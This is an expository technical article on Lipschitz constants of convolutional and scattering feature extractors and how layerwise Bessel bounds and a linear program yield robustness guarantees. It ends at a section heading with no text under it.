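# Lipschitz constants of neural feature extractors, and how bounded inputs make robustness guarantees possible

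## Lipschitz constants and layered feature extractors

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who worked with conditions of this kind in his studies of Fourier series and differential equations. In machine learning, the function is often a feature extractor, the part of a neural network that turns an input such as an image into numbers, called features, that a classifier uses to make its decision. The extractor's Lipschitz constant limits how much the features can change when the image changes slightly.

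Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an optimization procedure could make every network they studied misclassify every image they tried, using a barely visible change to the image. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and tried to explain them by examining how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, testing a network against known attacks gives no information about perturbations that nobody tried. A proved Lipschitz constant limits how far any perturbation of a given size can move the features. If that distance is too short to change the classifier's decision, the prediction holds for every perturbation up to that size, which is called a certified radius.

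### Norms and the definition

The distance between two signals depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm of a signal is the square root of its total energy, $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$. The sup norm, $\|x\|_\infty$, is its largest absolute value. The two can differ greatly. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels changes an image by 0.01 in the sup norm and by 1 in the L2 norm. Distances below are in the L2 norm unless stated otherwise.

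A function $f$ has global Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

A local Lipschitz constant satisfies the same inequality, but only for inputs in a stated region, such as a ball around one image. For $f(x)=x^2$, the constant is 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 20 on the interval from 0 to 10, and no finite constant works for the whole real line. A function whose constant is at most 1 never increases the distance between two inputs and is called nonexpansive or 1-Lipschitz.

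Definitions of the "local" Lipschitz constant vary. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, let both of the inputs being compared range over the region. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, fix one input at the center of a small ball and let only the other move. The second constant can be smaller, and it is enough to guarantee robustness for a single image, which only requires comparing that image with its neighbors.

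### Filters and matrices

A convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along a signal and outputs the weighted sum of the values at each position. The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Applied to the filter, it gives the factor, or gain, by which the convolution multiplies each wave. The energy of a signal equals the total energy of its waves (Parseval's formula), so the L2 Lipschitz constant of a convolution is the filter's largest gain. For example, the filter that subtracts the previous value from each value has gain 0 on a constant signal. Its largest gain is 2, on a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 2.

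The L2 Lipschitz constant of the layer $x \mapsto Wx+b$ is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest singular value of $W$, which is the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The offset $b$ doesn't affect the constant because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Convolutional layers in real networks mix many channels, so they have a matrix of gains at each frequency. Szegedy and colleagues use the largest spectral norm among these matrices as the layer's constant. In the sup norm, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values along any row.

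### The composition rule

Suppose $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x-y\|.$$

The constant of a composition is therefore at most the product of the constants. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is nonexpansive, so the product of the spectral norms is a valid bound for a network of matrices with ReLUs between them. If the inputs lie in a set $S$, the constant of $g$ need only hold on the values that $f$ takes on $S$, so restricting the input can give smaller constants at deeper layers too.

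The product can be far too large. Consider

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ each have spectral norm 100, so the product rule gives a bound of 10,000 for applying $A$ and then $B$. But $BA$ is the identity matrix, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is loose because the direction that $A$ stretches most is the one that $B$ shrinks most, whereas the rule allows for a vector that both matrices stretch by a factor of 100.

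The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants also overestimates the constant of trained networks. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows that the product is exact only if the direction each layer amplifies most, after passing through the nonlinearity, lines up with the direction the next layer amplifies most. In an idealized case, where each matrix stretches one random direction far more than all the others, the product is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for every nonlinearity, or roughly 100 for five linear layers. Scaman and Virmaux also trained small ReLU networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search found 17.1.

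For AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues listed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers, which multiply to about 790,000. Scaman and Virmaux, using different trained weights, obtained 36 million. Szegedy and colleagues were careful about what such figures mean: large upper bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, whereas small ones rule them out. (Small, here, has to mean small relative to the gap between the classifier's scores.)

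Every network with Lipschitz activations has a finite Lipschitz constant, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) makes the same point about approximating the constant to arbitrary accuracy. The product of the layers' constants is still used in practice because it is easy to compute and always a valid upper bound.

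### The Jacobian rule on convex sets

Derivatives give a second way to find the constant, and this one is exact. The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ of a smooth map $f$ is the matrix of its partial derivatives at $x$, and it gives the best linear approximation to $f$ near $x$. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. On a convex set with an interior, such as a ball or a box, the Lipschitz constant of $f$ equals the largest norm of the Jacobian on that set.

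To see why, take two points $x$ and $y$ in the set and walk from one to the other along the segment $x+t(y-x)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Adding up the small changes in $f$ along the way gives

$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J_f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt.$$

Let $M$ be the largest Jacobian norm on the set. The integrand always has length at most $M\|y-x\|$, so the integral does too, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $M$. The constant is also at least $M$, because near a point where the Jacobian norm reaches $M$, a small enough step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most makes the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily close to $M$.

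The argument can fail if the segment between the two points leaves the set. Let $f$ equal 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, and 1 on the interval from 1.1 to 2. Its derivative is zero wherever it is defined, but $f$ changes by 1 between the points 1 and 1.1, which gives a ratio of 10. The argument can also fail on a connected set. On a flat ring with a thin cut through it, the angle around the ring varies slowly along any path but jumps by almost a full turn between the two sides of the cut. Jordan and Dimakis state their version of the rule for open sets without mentioning convexity, but their proof integrates along the segment between the two points, so that segment must lie in the set. This condition is easy to meet for images, since all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a cube, which is convex. The set of recognizable photographs is not convex, because the midpoint of two photographs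 is a double exposure.

Researchers have used this rule to correct some common constants. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has slope $s(1-s)$ where its value is $s$, so its slope is at most 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives 1/4 as the sigmoid's exact Lipschitz constant, where earlier work had listed 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) corrects the constant for softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Many papers had assumed 1, but the largest norm of the Jacobian is 1/2. With two classes, the spectral norm of the Jacobian is $2s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability of either class, so it is at most 1/2.

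ReLU networks have kinks, where they are not differentiable. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, and Jordan and Dimakis show that the differentiable points suffice to determine the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network is linear on each of many polyhedral pieces, so its constant over a region is the largest matrix norm among the pieces in that region. *ExLipBaB* (2026) uses a form of this rule to compute the constant exactly. Software can still compute the wrong slope at a ReLU's kink. For example, $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0 and therefore computes a slope of 2 at $x=0$. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the weights that allow this error form a set of measure zero.

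Zou and colleagues used local linearization to examine the convolutional layers of AlexNet. For each image, they deleted the matrix rows and columns that ReLU and pooling had switched off, multiplied the remaining matrices, and took the spectral norm of the result. The largest value over 500 images was 1.44, whereas the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 2,510. They also compared a million random pairs of images, and the ratio of output distance to input distance never exceeded 0.0073. The steepest direction evidently changes from one image to the next, so comparing distant images reveals little about how much a small, well-chosen change can alter the output. Both experiments sampled the inputs, so 1.44 is a lower bound on the true constant and gives no guarantee for images outside the sample.

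### The structure of a feature extractor

A layer of a convolutional feature extractor takes in one or more signals, called channels, and passes them through a bank of filters. It then applies a pointwise nonlinearity, which acts on each value separately. ReLU and the modulus $|x|$ are typical choices, and both are nonexpansive. Some layers also merge several channels into one by adding them, taking a p-norm across them at each position, or multiplying them. The result is the input to the next layer.

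"Pooling" refers to two operations in this literature. In scattering networks, which are cascades of fixed filters with a modulus after each, it usually means smoothing a signal with an averaging filter before it leaves the network as a feature. In most image classifiers, it means keeping one summary value from each small block, most often the largest. Zou and colleagues treat this max pooling as a merge. For example, the signal (1, 3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 6, 7) is pooled in blocks of two by separating the first member of each pair, (1, 4, 1, 6), from the second, (3, 2, 5, 7), and keeping the larger value at each position, which gives (3, 4, 5, 7).

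Networks also differ in where the features come out. AlexNet passes on only what its last convolutional layer produces. A scattering network collects outputs from every layer, including a smoothed copy of the input itself. Balan, Singh and Zou (2017), in *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure such a collection by adding up energies. If $\Phi(f)$ denotes all the features of a signal $f$, and $f_N$ is the output at node $N$, then

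$$|||\Phi(f)||| = \Big(\sum_N \|f_N\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The composition rule alone does not cover this arrangement, because one change in the input affects many outputs at once. Luo and colleagues give the missing rule for L2 distances. When two maps act on the same input and their outputs are stacked, the square of the combined Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the squares of the two maps' constants.

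That rule is safe but can give a very loose bound. Balan and colleagues consider a scattering network with three layers and three branches at every node, which has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 outputs. The path to each output is nonexpansive, meaning its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so adding the squares of these constants gives 40. The correct figure is 1, because the filters in each layer divide the signal's energy among the branches, while the sum counts every branch as if it carried the full signal. A proof that tracks the filters' joint gain, known as their Bessel bound, gives the correct figure.

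### Squared bounds and constants

The 40 in that example limits the ratio of squared distances, so the constant it implies is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. Proofs about feature extractors tend to work with squares because energies add up across outputs and frequencies while distances do not. The vocabulary has not kept up. Zou and colleagues call $L$ a "Lipschitz bound" when

$$\sum_N \|f_N-\tilde f_N\|_2^2 \le L\,\|f-\tilde f\|_2^2$$

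for any two signals $f$ and $\tilde f$, and they reserve "Lipschitz constant" for $\sqrt{L}$. In the earlier paper by Balan and colleagues, "Lipschitz bound" is a squared quantity for the network as a whole and an unsquared one for the nonlinearities inside it. The "upper Lipschitz bounds" that Szegedy and colleagues list for AlexNet are unsquared. "Squared Lipschitz bound" is a clearer name for $L$.

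Mistaking the square of a Lipschitz constant for the constant itself has different effects above and below 1. If the square is 40, the constant is about 6.3, and using 40 instead gives a certified radius more than six times smaller than necessary, though the guarantee still holds. When the constant is below 1, its square is smaller, so the mistake overstates the layer's stability and can make a guarantee false. Zou and colleagues report a constant of 0.2628 for the first convolutional layer of their AlexNet. Using its square, 0.069, would make the layer seem almost four times as stable as the proof allows.

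## Proving stability layer by layer

Mallat's *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) introduced the scattering network and proved that it is nonexpansive. The proof follows the difference between two inputs through the network one layer at a time, using only how much energy each layer's filters can jointly produce. Later researchers extended this method to other filters, other nonlinearities and networks that merge channels.

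### The scattering network

A wavelet $\psi$ is a short oscillation whose values average to zero. Stretched and rotated copies of it, written $\psi_\lambda$, respond to different frequency bands and orientations, and a separate averaging filter $\phi$ covers the lowest frequencies. A scattering network convolves the signal $f$ with each wavelet and takes the modulus:

$$U[\lambda]f = |f * \psi_\lambda|.$$

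Averaging the wavelet's output without the modulus would leave almost nothing, because the positive and negative values cancel. The modulus replaces the oscillation with its envelope, which varies more slowly and remains after averaging. For example, if a sound contains tones at 100 and 103 hertz and both lie in the band of the same complex-valued wavelet, the modulus oscillates at 3 hertz, the difference between them.

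Smoothing the envelope with $\phi$ gives a feature that hardly changes when the signal shifts a little, but it also blurs the envelope's details. To recover them, the network filters the envelope with the wavelets again, takes the modulus again, and repeats. A path $p=(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m)$ lists the wavelets in the order in which they act, and the feature for that path is

$$S[p]f = \big|\cdots\big||f*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|\cdots*\psi_{\lambda_m}\big| * \phi.$$

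The empty path gives $f*\phi$, the smoothed copy of the input.

Mallat's definition includes every finite path, so the full transform has infinitely many outputs, of which programs compute only a small subset. The modulus moves energy toward lower frequencies, so a path carries little energy unless each wavelet responds to lower frequencies than the one before. For a single spike and one common wavelet in one dimension, Mallat found that over 99.5% of the energy followed such paths. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a study of textures, keeps only these paths, up to a maximum length. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant still holds when paths are left out, because each output adds a nonnegative amount to the squared distance between two sets of features.

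### The Bessel bound of a layer

Suppose that the filters $g_1,\dots,g_n$ all act on the same signal. Their Bessel bound is the smallest number $B$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f*g_i\|_2^2 \le B\,\|f\|_2^2 \quad\text{for every signal } f.$$

Let $\hat f$ be the Fourier transform of $f$, and let $|\hat g_i(\omega)|$ be the gain of filter $g_i$ at frequency $\omega$. By Parseval's formula, the energy of $f*g_i$ is the integral of $|\hat f(\omega)|^2|\hat g_i(\omega)|^2$ over all frequencies. Adding up the filters gives

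$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f*g_i\|_2^2=\int |\hat f(\omega)|^2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat g_i(\omega)|^2\Big)\,d\omega,$$

so the Bessel bound is the largest value, over all frequencies, of the filters' summed squared gains:

$$B=\sup_\omega \sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat g_i(\omega)|^2.$$

Summing the filters' squared gains at each frequency before taking the maximum can give a smaller bound than adding their squared Lipschitz constants. For example, one filter might output the average of each value and the previous one, and another half their difference. For a wave whose phase advances by $\theta$ per step, their gains are $|\cos(\theta/2)|$ and $|\sin(\theta/2)|$. Each gain has a maximum of 1, so adding the squared Lipschitz constants gives 2. But the gains peak at different frequencies, and their squares sum to $\cos^2(\theta/2)+\sin^2(\theta/2)=1$ at every frequency, so the Bessel bound is 1.

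In a scattering network, each signal that enters a layer goes to the averaging filter, which produces an output, and to the wavelets, which feed the next layer. The layer's Bessel bound covers both groups of filters:

$$B=\sup_\omega\Big(|\hat\phi(\omega)|^2+\sum_\lambda|\hat\psi_\lambda(\omega)|^2\Big).$$

Mallat chose wavelets for which the expression in parentheses equals 1 at every frequency. This requirement, the Littlewood–Paley condition, means that the wavelets and the averaging filter together preserve the signal's energy exactly. If different nodes of a layer use different filters, the layer's Bessel bound is the largest of the nodes' bounds.

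### The theorem and its proof

Balan and colleagues proved a version of Mallat's result in which the Bessel bounds can take any finite values. Number the layers from 1 to $N$, where layer $N$ contains only averaging filters that turn the last signals into outputs. (A network with three rounds of wavelets therefore has $N=4$.) Let $B_m$ be the Bessel bound of layer $m$, and let every nonlinearity be nonexpansive. Then for any two signals $f$ and $h$,

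$$|||\Phi(f)-\Phi(h)|||^2 \;\le\; B_1\prod_{m=2}^{N}\max(1,B_m)\;\|f-h\|_2^2.$$

The squared Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' Bessel bounds, except that any bound below 1 after the first layer counts as 1.

The proof compares how the network processes two inputs, $f$ and $h$. Let $y_{m-1}$ be the total squared distance between the two sets of signals entering layer $m$, so that $y_0=\|f-h\|_2^2$. Let $z_m$ be the total squared distance between the two sets of outputs from layer $m$. The goal is to bound $z_1+z_2+\dots+z_N$.

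Consider one node in layer $m$, and let $u$ and $v$ be the signals that reach it from $f$ and $h$. After a filter $g$ and the modulus, their distance satisfies

$$\big\||u*g|-|v*g|\big\|_2\le\|u*g-v*g\|_2=\|(u-v)*g\|_2.$$

The inequality holds because the modulus is nonexpansive, and the equality holds because convolution is linear. This removes the nonlinearity, so we only need to determine how the filters act on the single signal $u-v$.

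The Bessel bound answers it. The averaging filter and the other filters at this node all act on $u-v$, so the energies of their results add up to at most $B_m\|u-v\|_2^2$. Adding up all the nodes in the layer gives

$$y_m+z_m\le B_m\,y_{m-1}.$$

This is the central inequality. The difference entering a layer either leaves as output or moves on to the next layer, and the two parts together are at most $B_m$ times what came in. Nothing moves on from the last layer, so $y_N=0$.

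Rewriting the inequality as $z_m\le B_m y_{m-1}-y_m$ and adding up all the layers gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{N}z_m\;\le\;B_1y_0+\sum_{m=2}^{N}(B_m-1)\,y_{m-1}.$$

If every Bessel bound is 1, as in Mallat's network, the terms in the last sum vanish and the total is at most $y_0$. The features are then no farther apart than the inputs, however many layers the network has.

For general Bessel bounds, write $\tilde B_m=\max(1,B_m)$ for $m\ge2$, and let $P_m=B_1\tilde B_2\cdots\tilde B_m$, with $P_1=B_1$. Ignoring the outputs in the central inequality gives $y_m\le B_my_{m-1}$, and repeating this from the first layer onward gives $y_m\le P_m y_0$. Replacing $B_m$ by $\tilde B_m$ makes every coefficient in the sum nonnegative, so substituting the upper bound for $y_{m-1}$ is safe:

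$$\sum_{m=1}^{N}z_m\le\Big(P_1+\sum_{m=2}^{N}(\tilde B_m-1)P_{m-1}\Big)y_0=\Big(P_1+\sum_{m=2}^{N}(P_m-P_{m-1})\Big)y_0=P_N\,y_0.$$

The middle sum telescopes: each $P_m$ cancels against the next term, and only $P_N$ remains.

The theorem counts Bessel bounds below 1 as 1 because later layers cannot undo a difference that an earlier layer has already output. Suppose the first averaging filter has gain 1 at low frequencies, and two inputs differ only by a very slow wave. Almost all of the difference goes into the first output, and shrinking the second layer's filters, even to zero, does not reduce that part of the difference. The first layer is exempt from this rule because every difference passes through it.

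The theorem extends to infinitely many layers if the infinite product is finite. This covers Mallat's full transform, in which every factor is 1.

### Other filters, nonlinearities and domains

The proof doesn't require the filters to be wavelets, so Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, included learned and random filters and let each layer have its own filters, nonlinearity and pooling. The nonlinearity in layer $n$ can have any Lipschitz constant $L_n$, and the pooling operation any constant $R_n$, provided that both map the zero signal to zero. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but the logistic sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, so it has to be shifted down first. Their theory covers pooling by subsampling and averaging, but not max pooling.

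Their condition on each layer, which they call admissibility, is

$$\max\{B_n,\;B_nL_n^2R_n^2\}\le1.$$

If every layer satisfies $B_n \le 1$ and $B_nL_n^2R_n^2 \le 1$, the whole feature extractor has Lipschitz constant at most 1. The first bound covers the filter that produces the layer's output, which has no nonlinearity after it. The second covers the other filters, because the nonlinearity and pooling that follow them can multiply the energy of a difference by a further $L_n^2R_n^2$.

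The result also follows from the theorem of Balan and colleagues, who point out that a filter can absorb the constant of the nonlinearity after it. Multiplying the gains on the second route by $L_nR_n$ raises the layer's Bessel bound to at most the larger of $B_n$ and $B_nL_n^2R_n^2$. If this larger value is at most 1 in every layer, the product over all layers is also at most 1.

Wiatowski and Bölcskei call their condition easy to meet, since it only takes rescaling. Dividing every filter in a layer by $\sqrt{C}$ divides the Bessel bound by $C$, so a layer with a bound of 9 needs its filters divided by 3. A finer method divides each filter's gain at every frequency by the square root of the summed squared gains there, so that the new squared gains sum to exactly 1 at every frequency. But dividing the filters by 3 also shrinks the differences between cats and dogs that a classifier relies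 on, and the shrinkage compounds in a deep network. A constant of 1 obtained this way therefore does not by itself make a prediction harder to change. The theorem of Balan and colleagues gives a bound without rescaling the filters.

Mallat's paper uses the word "admissible" differently, to describe wavelets for which all of the signal's energy eventually reaches the outputs. This property is harder to prove than the Lipschitz bound, which doesn't depend on it and needs only an upper limit on energy. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (2026) reviews later results, including a proof of the property under much weaker assumptions about the wavelets. For some signals, though, the energy left inside a wavelet network can fall arbitrarily slowly from layer to layer, while in some networks with evenly spaced frequency bands it falls exponentially fast.

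Preserving energy also does not guarantee preserving distances. If a signal $f$ contains no frequencies that the averaging filter passes, then $f$ and $-f$ have the same scattering features despite being $2\|f\|$ apart, because $f*\phi$ is zero and the modulus removes the sign from everything else. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant cannot rule this out, because it limits how far apart features can move but does not ensure that different inputs remain distinguishable.

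The argument also works for signals that are not sounds or images. Arias, Barbieri and Hernández (2025), in *Scattering Networks on Noncommutative Finite Groups*, built scattering networks for functions on finite groups, such as the group of all reorderings of a list. The order of two operations can matter in such a group, and the Fourier transform of a function on it consists of matrices. Each wavelet multiplies each of these matrices by a number. If the squares of the numbers applied to each matrix add up to 1, the filters preserve energy and the resulting network is again nonexpansive.

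### The Haar network

The 40-output network from the previous section shows how much we gain by proving stability layer by layer. Balan and colleagues built it from the Haar wavelet, which equals 1 on the first half of the unit interval, −1 on the second half, and 0 elsewhere. Each node has three branches, which use the wavelet at lengths 1, 2 and 4. The averaging filter takes the mean over a window of length 8.

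By Young's inequality, a convolution multiplies the L2 norm by at most the filter's total absolute weight. That weight is 1 for every filter here, including the stretched ones, because stretching a filter also lowers its height. Every path is therefore nonexpansive, so counting path by path gives the squared bound of 40.

Using the filters' exact gains would improve the count, but not by enough. The Haar wavelet's largest squared gain is about 0.525, so a path through $k$ wavelets has a squared bound of at most $0.525^k$. There are $3^k$ such paths, and adding their squared bounds for $k=0,1,2,3$ gives about 9.

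The layer proof needs the summed squared gains, which can be worked out by hand. Let $\operatorname{sinc}(x)=\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$, with $\operatorname{sinc}(0)=1$. The double-angle formula gives $\operatorname{sinc}(2x)=\operatorname{sinc}(x)\cos(\pi x)$. The squared gain of the Haar wavelet at frequency $\omega$ is therefore

$$\operatorname{sinc}^2(\omega/2)\,\sin^2(\pi\omega/2)=\operatorname{sinc}^2(\omega/2)-\operatorname{sinc}^2(\omega).$$

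Stretching the wavelet to length 2 or 4 replaces $\omega$ with $2\omega$ or $4\omega$. When the three squared gains are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\operatorname{sinc}^2(\omega/2)-\operatorname{sinc}^2(4\omega)$. The averaging filter contributes $\operatorname{sinc}^2(8\omega)$, so the total is

$$\operatorname{sinc}^2(\omega/2)-\big(\operatorname{sinc}^2(4\omega)-\operatorname{sinc}^2(8\omega)\big).$$

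The expression in parentheses is never negative because it is the squared gain of a Haar wavelet of length 8, which this network leaves out. The total is at most $\operatorname{sinc}^2(\omega/2)$, which is at most 1, and the total equals 1 at $\omega=0$, so the Bessel bound of each of the first three layers is 1. The last layer contains only the averaging filter, whose largest gain is also 1. By the theorem, the squared Lipschitz bound is 1.

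The upper bound of 1 cannot be lowered, so the network's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The averaging filter has gain 1 at frequency zero, so if two inputs differ by a very slow wave, the first output alone preserves nearly all of their distance. Slowing the wave further brings the ratio of output distance to input distance as close to 1 as desired.

### Merging channels

In a scattering network, each filter has one input, so paths never merge after they branch. Most image classifiers, however, recombine their channels. If the network adds channels before applying the nonlinearity, the operation is still linear, and Zou and colleagues use the square of the largest spectral norm among the layer's gain matrices as the layer's Bessel bound. If the network merges channels after the nonlinearity, these matrices no longer describe the merge, and the proof needs a separate estimate.

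Suppose first that the merge adds $K$ channels. If the channels change by $a_1,\dots,a_K$ at some position, their sum changes by $a_1+\dots+a_K$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(a_1+\dots+a_K)^2\le K\,(a_1^2+\dots+a_K^2).$$

Summing $K$ channels can therefore increase the squared distance by a factor of $K$, which happens when every channel changes by the same amount. For example, if four channels each rise by 1, their squared changes add up to 4, but their sum rises by 4, which is 16 when squared. Taking the mean instead of the sum divides the squared change by $K^2$, so the factor falls to $1/K$.

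A p-norm merge outputs $(|y_1|^p+\dots+|y_K|^p)^{1/p}$ at each position. By the triangle inequality, this number changes by at most the p-norm of the channels' changes. For $p\ge2$ the p-norm of a list is never larger than its L2 norm, so the merge doesn't increase the squared distance. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the p-norm can exceed the L2 norm by a factor of up to $K^{1/p-1/2}$. Squaring this and combining the two cases gives a factor of

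$$K^{\max(0,\;2/p-1)}.$$

With $p=1$ the factor is $K$, the same as for a sum. With eight channels and $p=1.5$ it is $8^{1/3}=2$.

Max pooling is the case $p=\infty$, with a factor of 1, so this approach covers the operation that Wiatowski and Bölcskei had to leave out. When the pooling blocks do not overlap, splitting the signal into channels preserves its energy, and the whole operation is nonexpansive. If they do overlap, the same value appears in several blocks, and the squared bound can be as large as the number of blocks that share it.

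Products of channels fit the same scheme, with a factor of $K$, but only if the multiplied signals stay between −1 and 1.

These factors enter the theorem through the Bessel bounds. If filter $g_k$ feeds a merge with factor $\ell_k$, its squared gain counts $\ell_k$ times:

$$B=\sup_\omega\Big(|\hat\phi(\omega)|^2+\sum_k \ell_k\,|\hat g_k(\omega)|^2\Big).$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged. Some networks merge signals from different layers, for example by adding a layer's input to its output. Balan and colleagues handle this by inserting a filter with gain 1 at every frequency, which carries the earlier signal unchanged to the layer where the merge happens.

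Zou and colleagues also allow a layer to shrink its signals, replacing $f(x)$ with $f(Dx)$. In $d$ dimensions this divides the energy by $D^d$, and their Bessel bounds include that factor. This factor applies only to continuous signals. Keeping every second value of a list preserves all of its energy if the discarded values are zero, so the bounds for pixel images need a separate calculation.

Balan and colleagues tried the method on a network with p-norm merges and one product. Counting path by path gave a Lipschitz constant of 98.3. The layer proof gave $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, which holds as long as the two multiplied signals stay between −1 and 1. In a million random pairs of signals, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 1.19. Path counting gave a much larger constant because it used Young's inequality, which bounds each filter by its total absolute weight, about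 2, when its largest gain was only 1. This roughly doubled the estimate at every filter. Path counting also did not account for the filters occupying mostly separate frequency bands.

### A linear program for the bound

The product formula can still overestimate. It allows the difference between two signals to grow by the full factor $B_m$ on its way to the next layer, even if part of that growth is only possible in the outputs. Zou and colleagues remove this slack by giving each layer three Bessel bounds:

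- $B_m$, the joint bound used so far, limits the outputs and the signals for the next layer together.
- $B_m^{\text{next}}$ limits only the signals that go on to the next layer.
- $B_m^{\text{out}}$ limits only the outputs.

The running totals from the proof then satisfy three inequalities in each layer, and the worst case is the solution of a linear program, the problem of maximizing a sum under linear constraints:

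$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & z_1+z_2+\dots+z_N\\
\text{subject to}\quad & y_0=1,\quad y_N=0,\\
& y_m+z_m\le B_m\,y_{m-1},\\
& y_m\le B_m^{\text{next}}\,y_{m-1},\\
& z_m\le B_m^{\text{out}}\,y_{m-1},\\
& y_m,\;z_m\ge0.
\end{aligned}$$

Setting $y_0=1$ expresses every squared distance relative to the squared distance between the inputs. For any two signals, the squared distances inside the network satisfy all of these constraints, so the ratio of the squared output distance to the squared input distance cannot exceed the program's maximum, which is therefore a squared Lipschitz bound. Standard software finds this maximum in time polynomial in the number of layers.

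Dropping constraints makes the program easier to solve but can only raise its maximum. Using the joint bounds alone leads to a product formula, $\prod_m\max(1,B_m)$, which is the earlier theorem with the first layer rounded up to 1 as well. Using only the two separate bounds gives a sum with one term for each layer's outputs:

$$B_1^{\text{out}}+\sum_{m=2}^{N}B_m^{\text{out}}\,B_1^{\text{next}}B_2^{\text{next}}\cdots B_{m-1}^{\text{next}}.$$

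Zou and colleagues compare the three methods on a toy network with four layers and all three kinds of merge. They list these Bessel bounds:

| Layer | $B_m$ | $B_m^{\text{next}}$ | $B_m^{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2e^{-1/3}$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $2e^{-1/3}$ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values in the table do not quite match the filters printed in the paper. In the first layer, for example, two filters overlap at a frequency where each has gain $e^{-1/3}$. Their squared gains add up to $2e^{-2/3}$, about 1.03, but the value in the table is $2e^{-1/3}$, about 1.43. The example still works as a comparison of the three methods on a given set of Bessel bounds.

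The program is small enough to solve by hand, starting from the last layer. Write $c=2e^{-1/3}\approx1.433$.

1. In layer 4, each unit of squared distance that enters can produce at most one unit of output, so $z_4\le y_3$.
2. In layer 3, it follows that $z_3+z_4\le z_3+y_3\le2y_2$. Each unit entering layer 3 is therefore worth at most 2 units of output. Sending everything on to layer 4 achieves this.
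3. In layer 2, a unit sent onward is worth 2, and a unit sent to the outputs is worth 1. The best choice is to send on as much as possible, $y_2=y_1$, and to output the rest of the joint allowance, $z_2=(c-1)y_1$. Each unit entering layer 2 is then worth $2+(c-1)=c+1$.
4. In layer 1, a unit sent onward is worth $c+1$, which again beats 1. So $y_1=1$ and $z_1=c-1$, and the total is $(c+1)+(c-1)=2c$.

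The maximum is $2c=4e^{-1/3}\approx2.866$. The product formula gives $c\cdot c\cdot2\cdot1=8e^{-2/3}\approx4.107$, which the paper prints as 4.102, and the sum formula gives $1+1+1+2=5$. All three are squared bounds, so the Lipschitz constants they imply are closer together:

| Method | Squared Lipschitz bound | Implied Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 2.866 | 1.69 |
| Product of joint bounds | 4.107 | 2.03 |
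| Sum over the layers' outputs | 5 | 2.24 |

The product formula is too large because it allows the difference to grow by a factor of 1.433 through each of the first two layers, although $B_m^{\text{next}}=1$ allows no growth there. The sum formula is also too large, because it allows each of these layers to send a full unit to its outputs and another to the next layer, 2 in total, although the joint bound allows only 1.433.

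For networks whose features all come from the last layer, such as AlexNet, the linear program gives the same result as multiplying the layers' bounds. No features are output from the earlier layers, so $B_m^{\text{out}}=0$ in each of them. Every difference then passes through every layer, so a layer bound below 1 reduces the overall bound by that full factor.

According to Zou and colleagues, the program's bound is the best possible given only the Bessel bounds. Particular filters can have a much smaller constant, because the program, like the product of spectral norms, assumes that the worst cases of successive layers occur together.

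## Why some nonlinearities have no global Lipschitz constant

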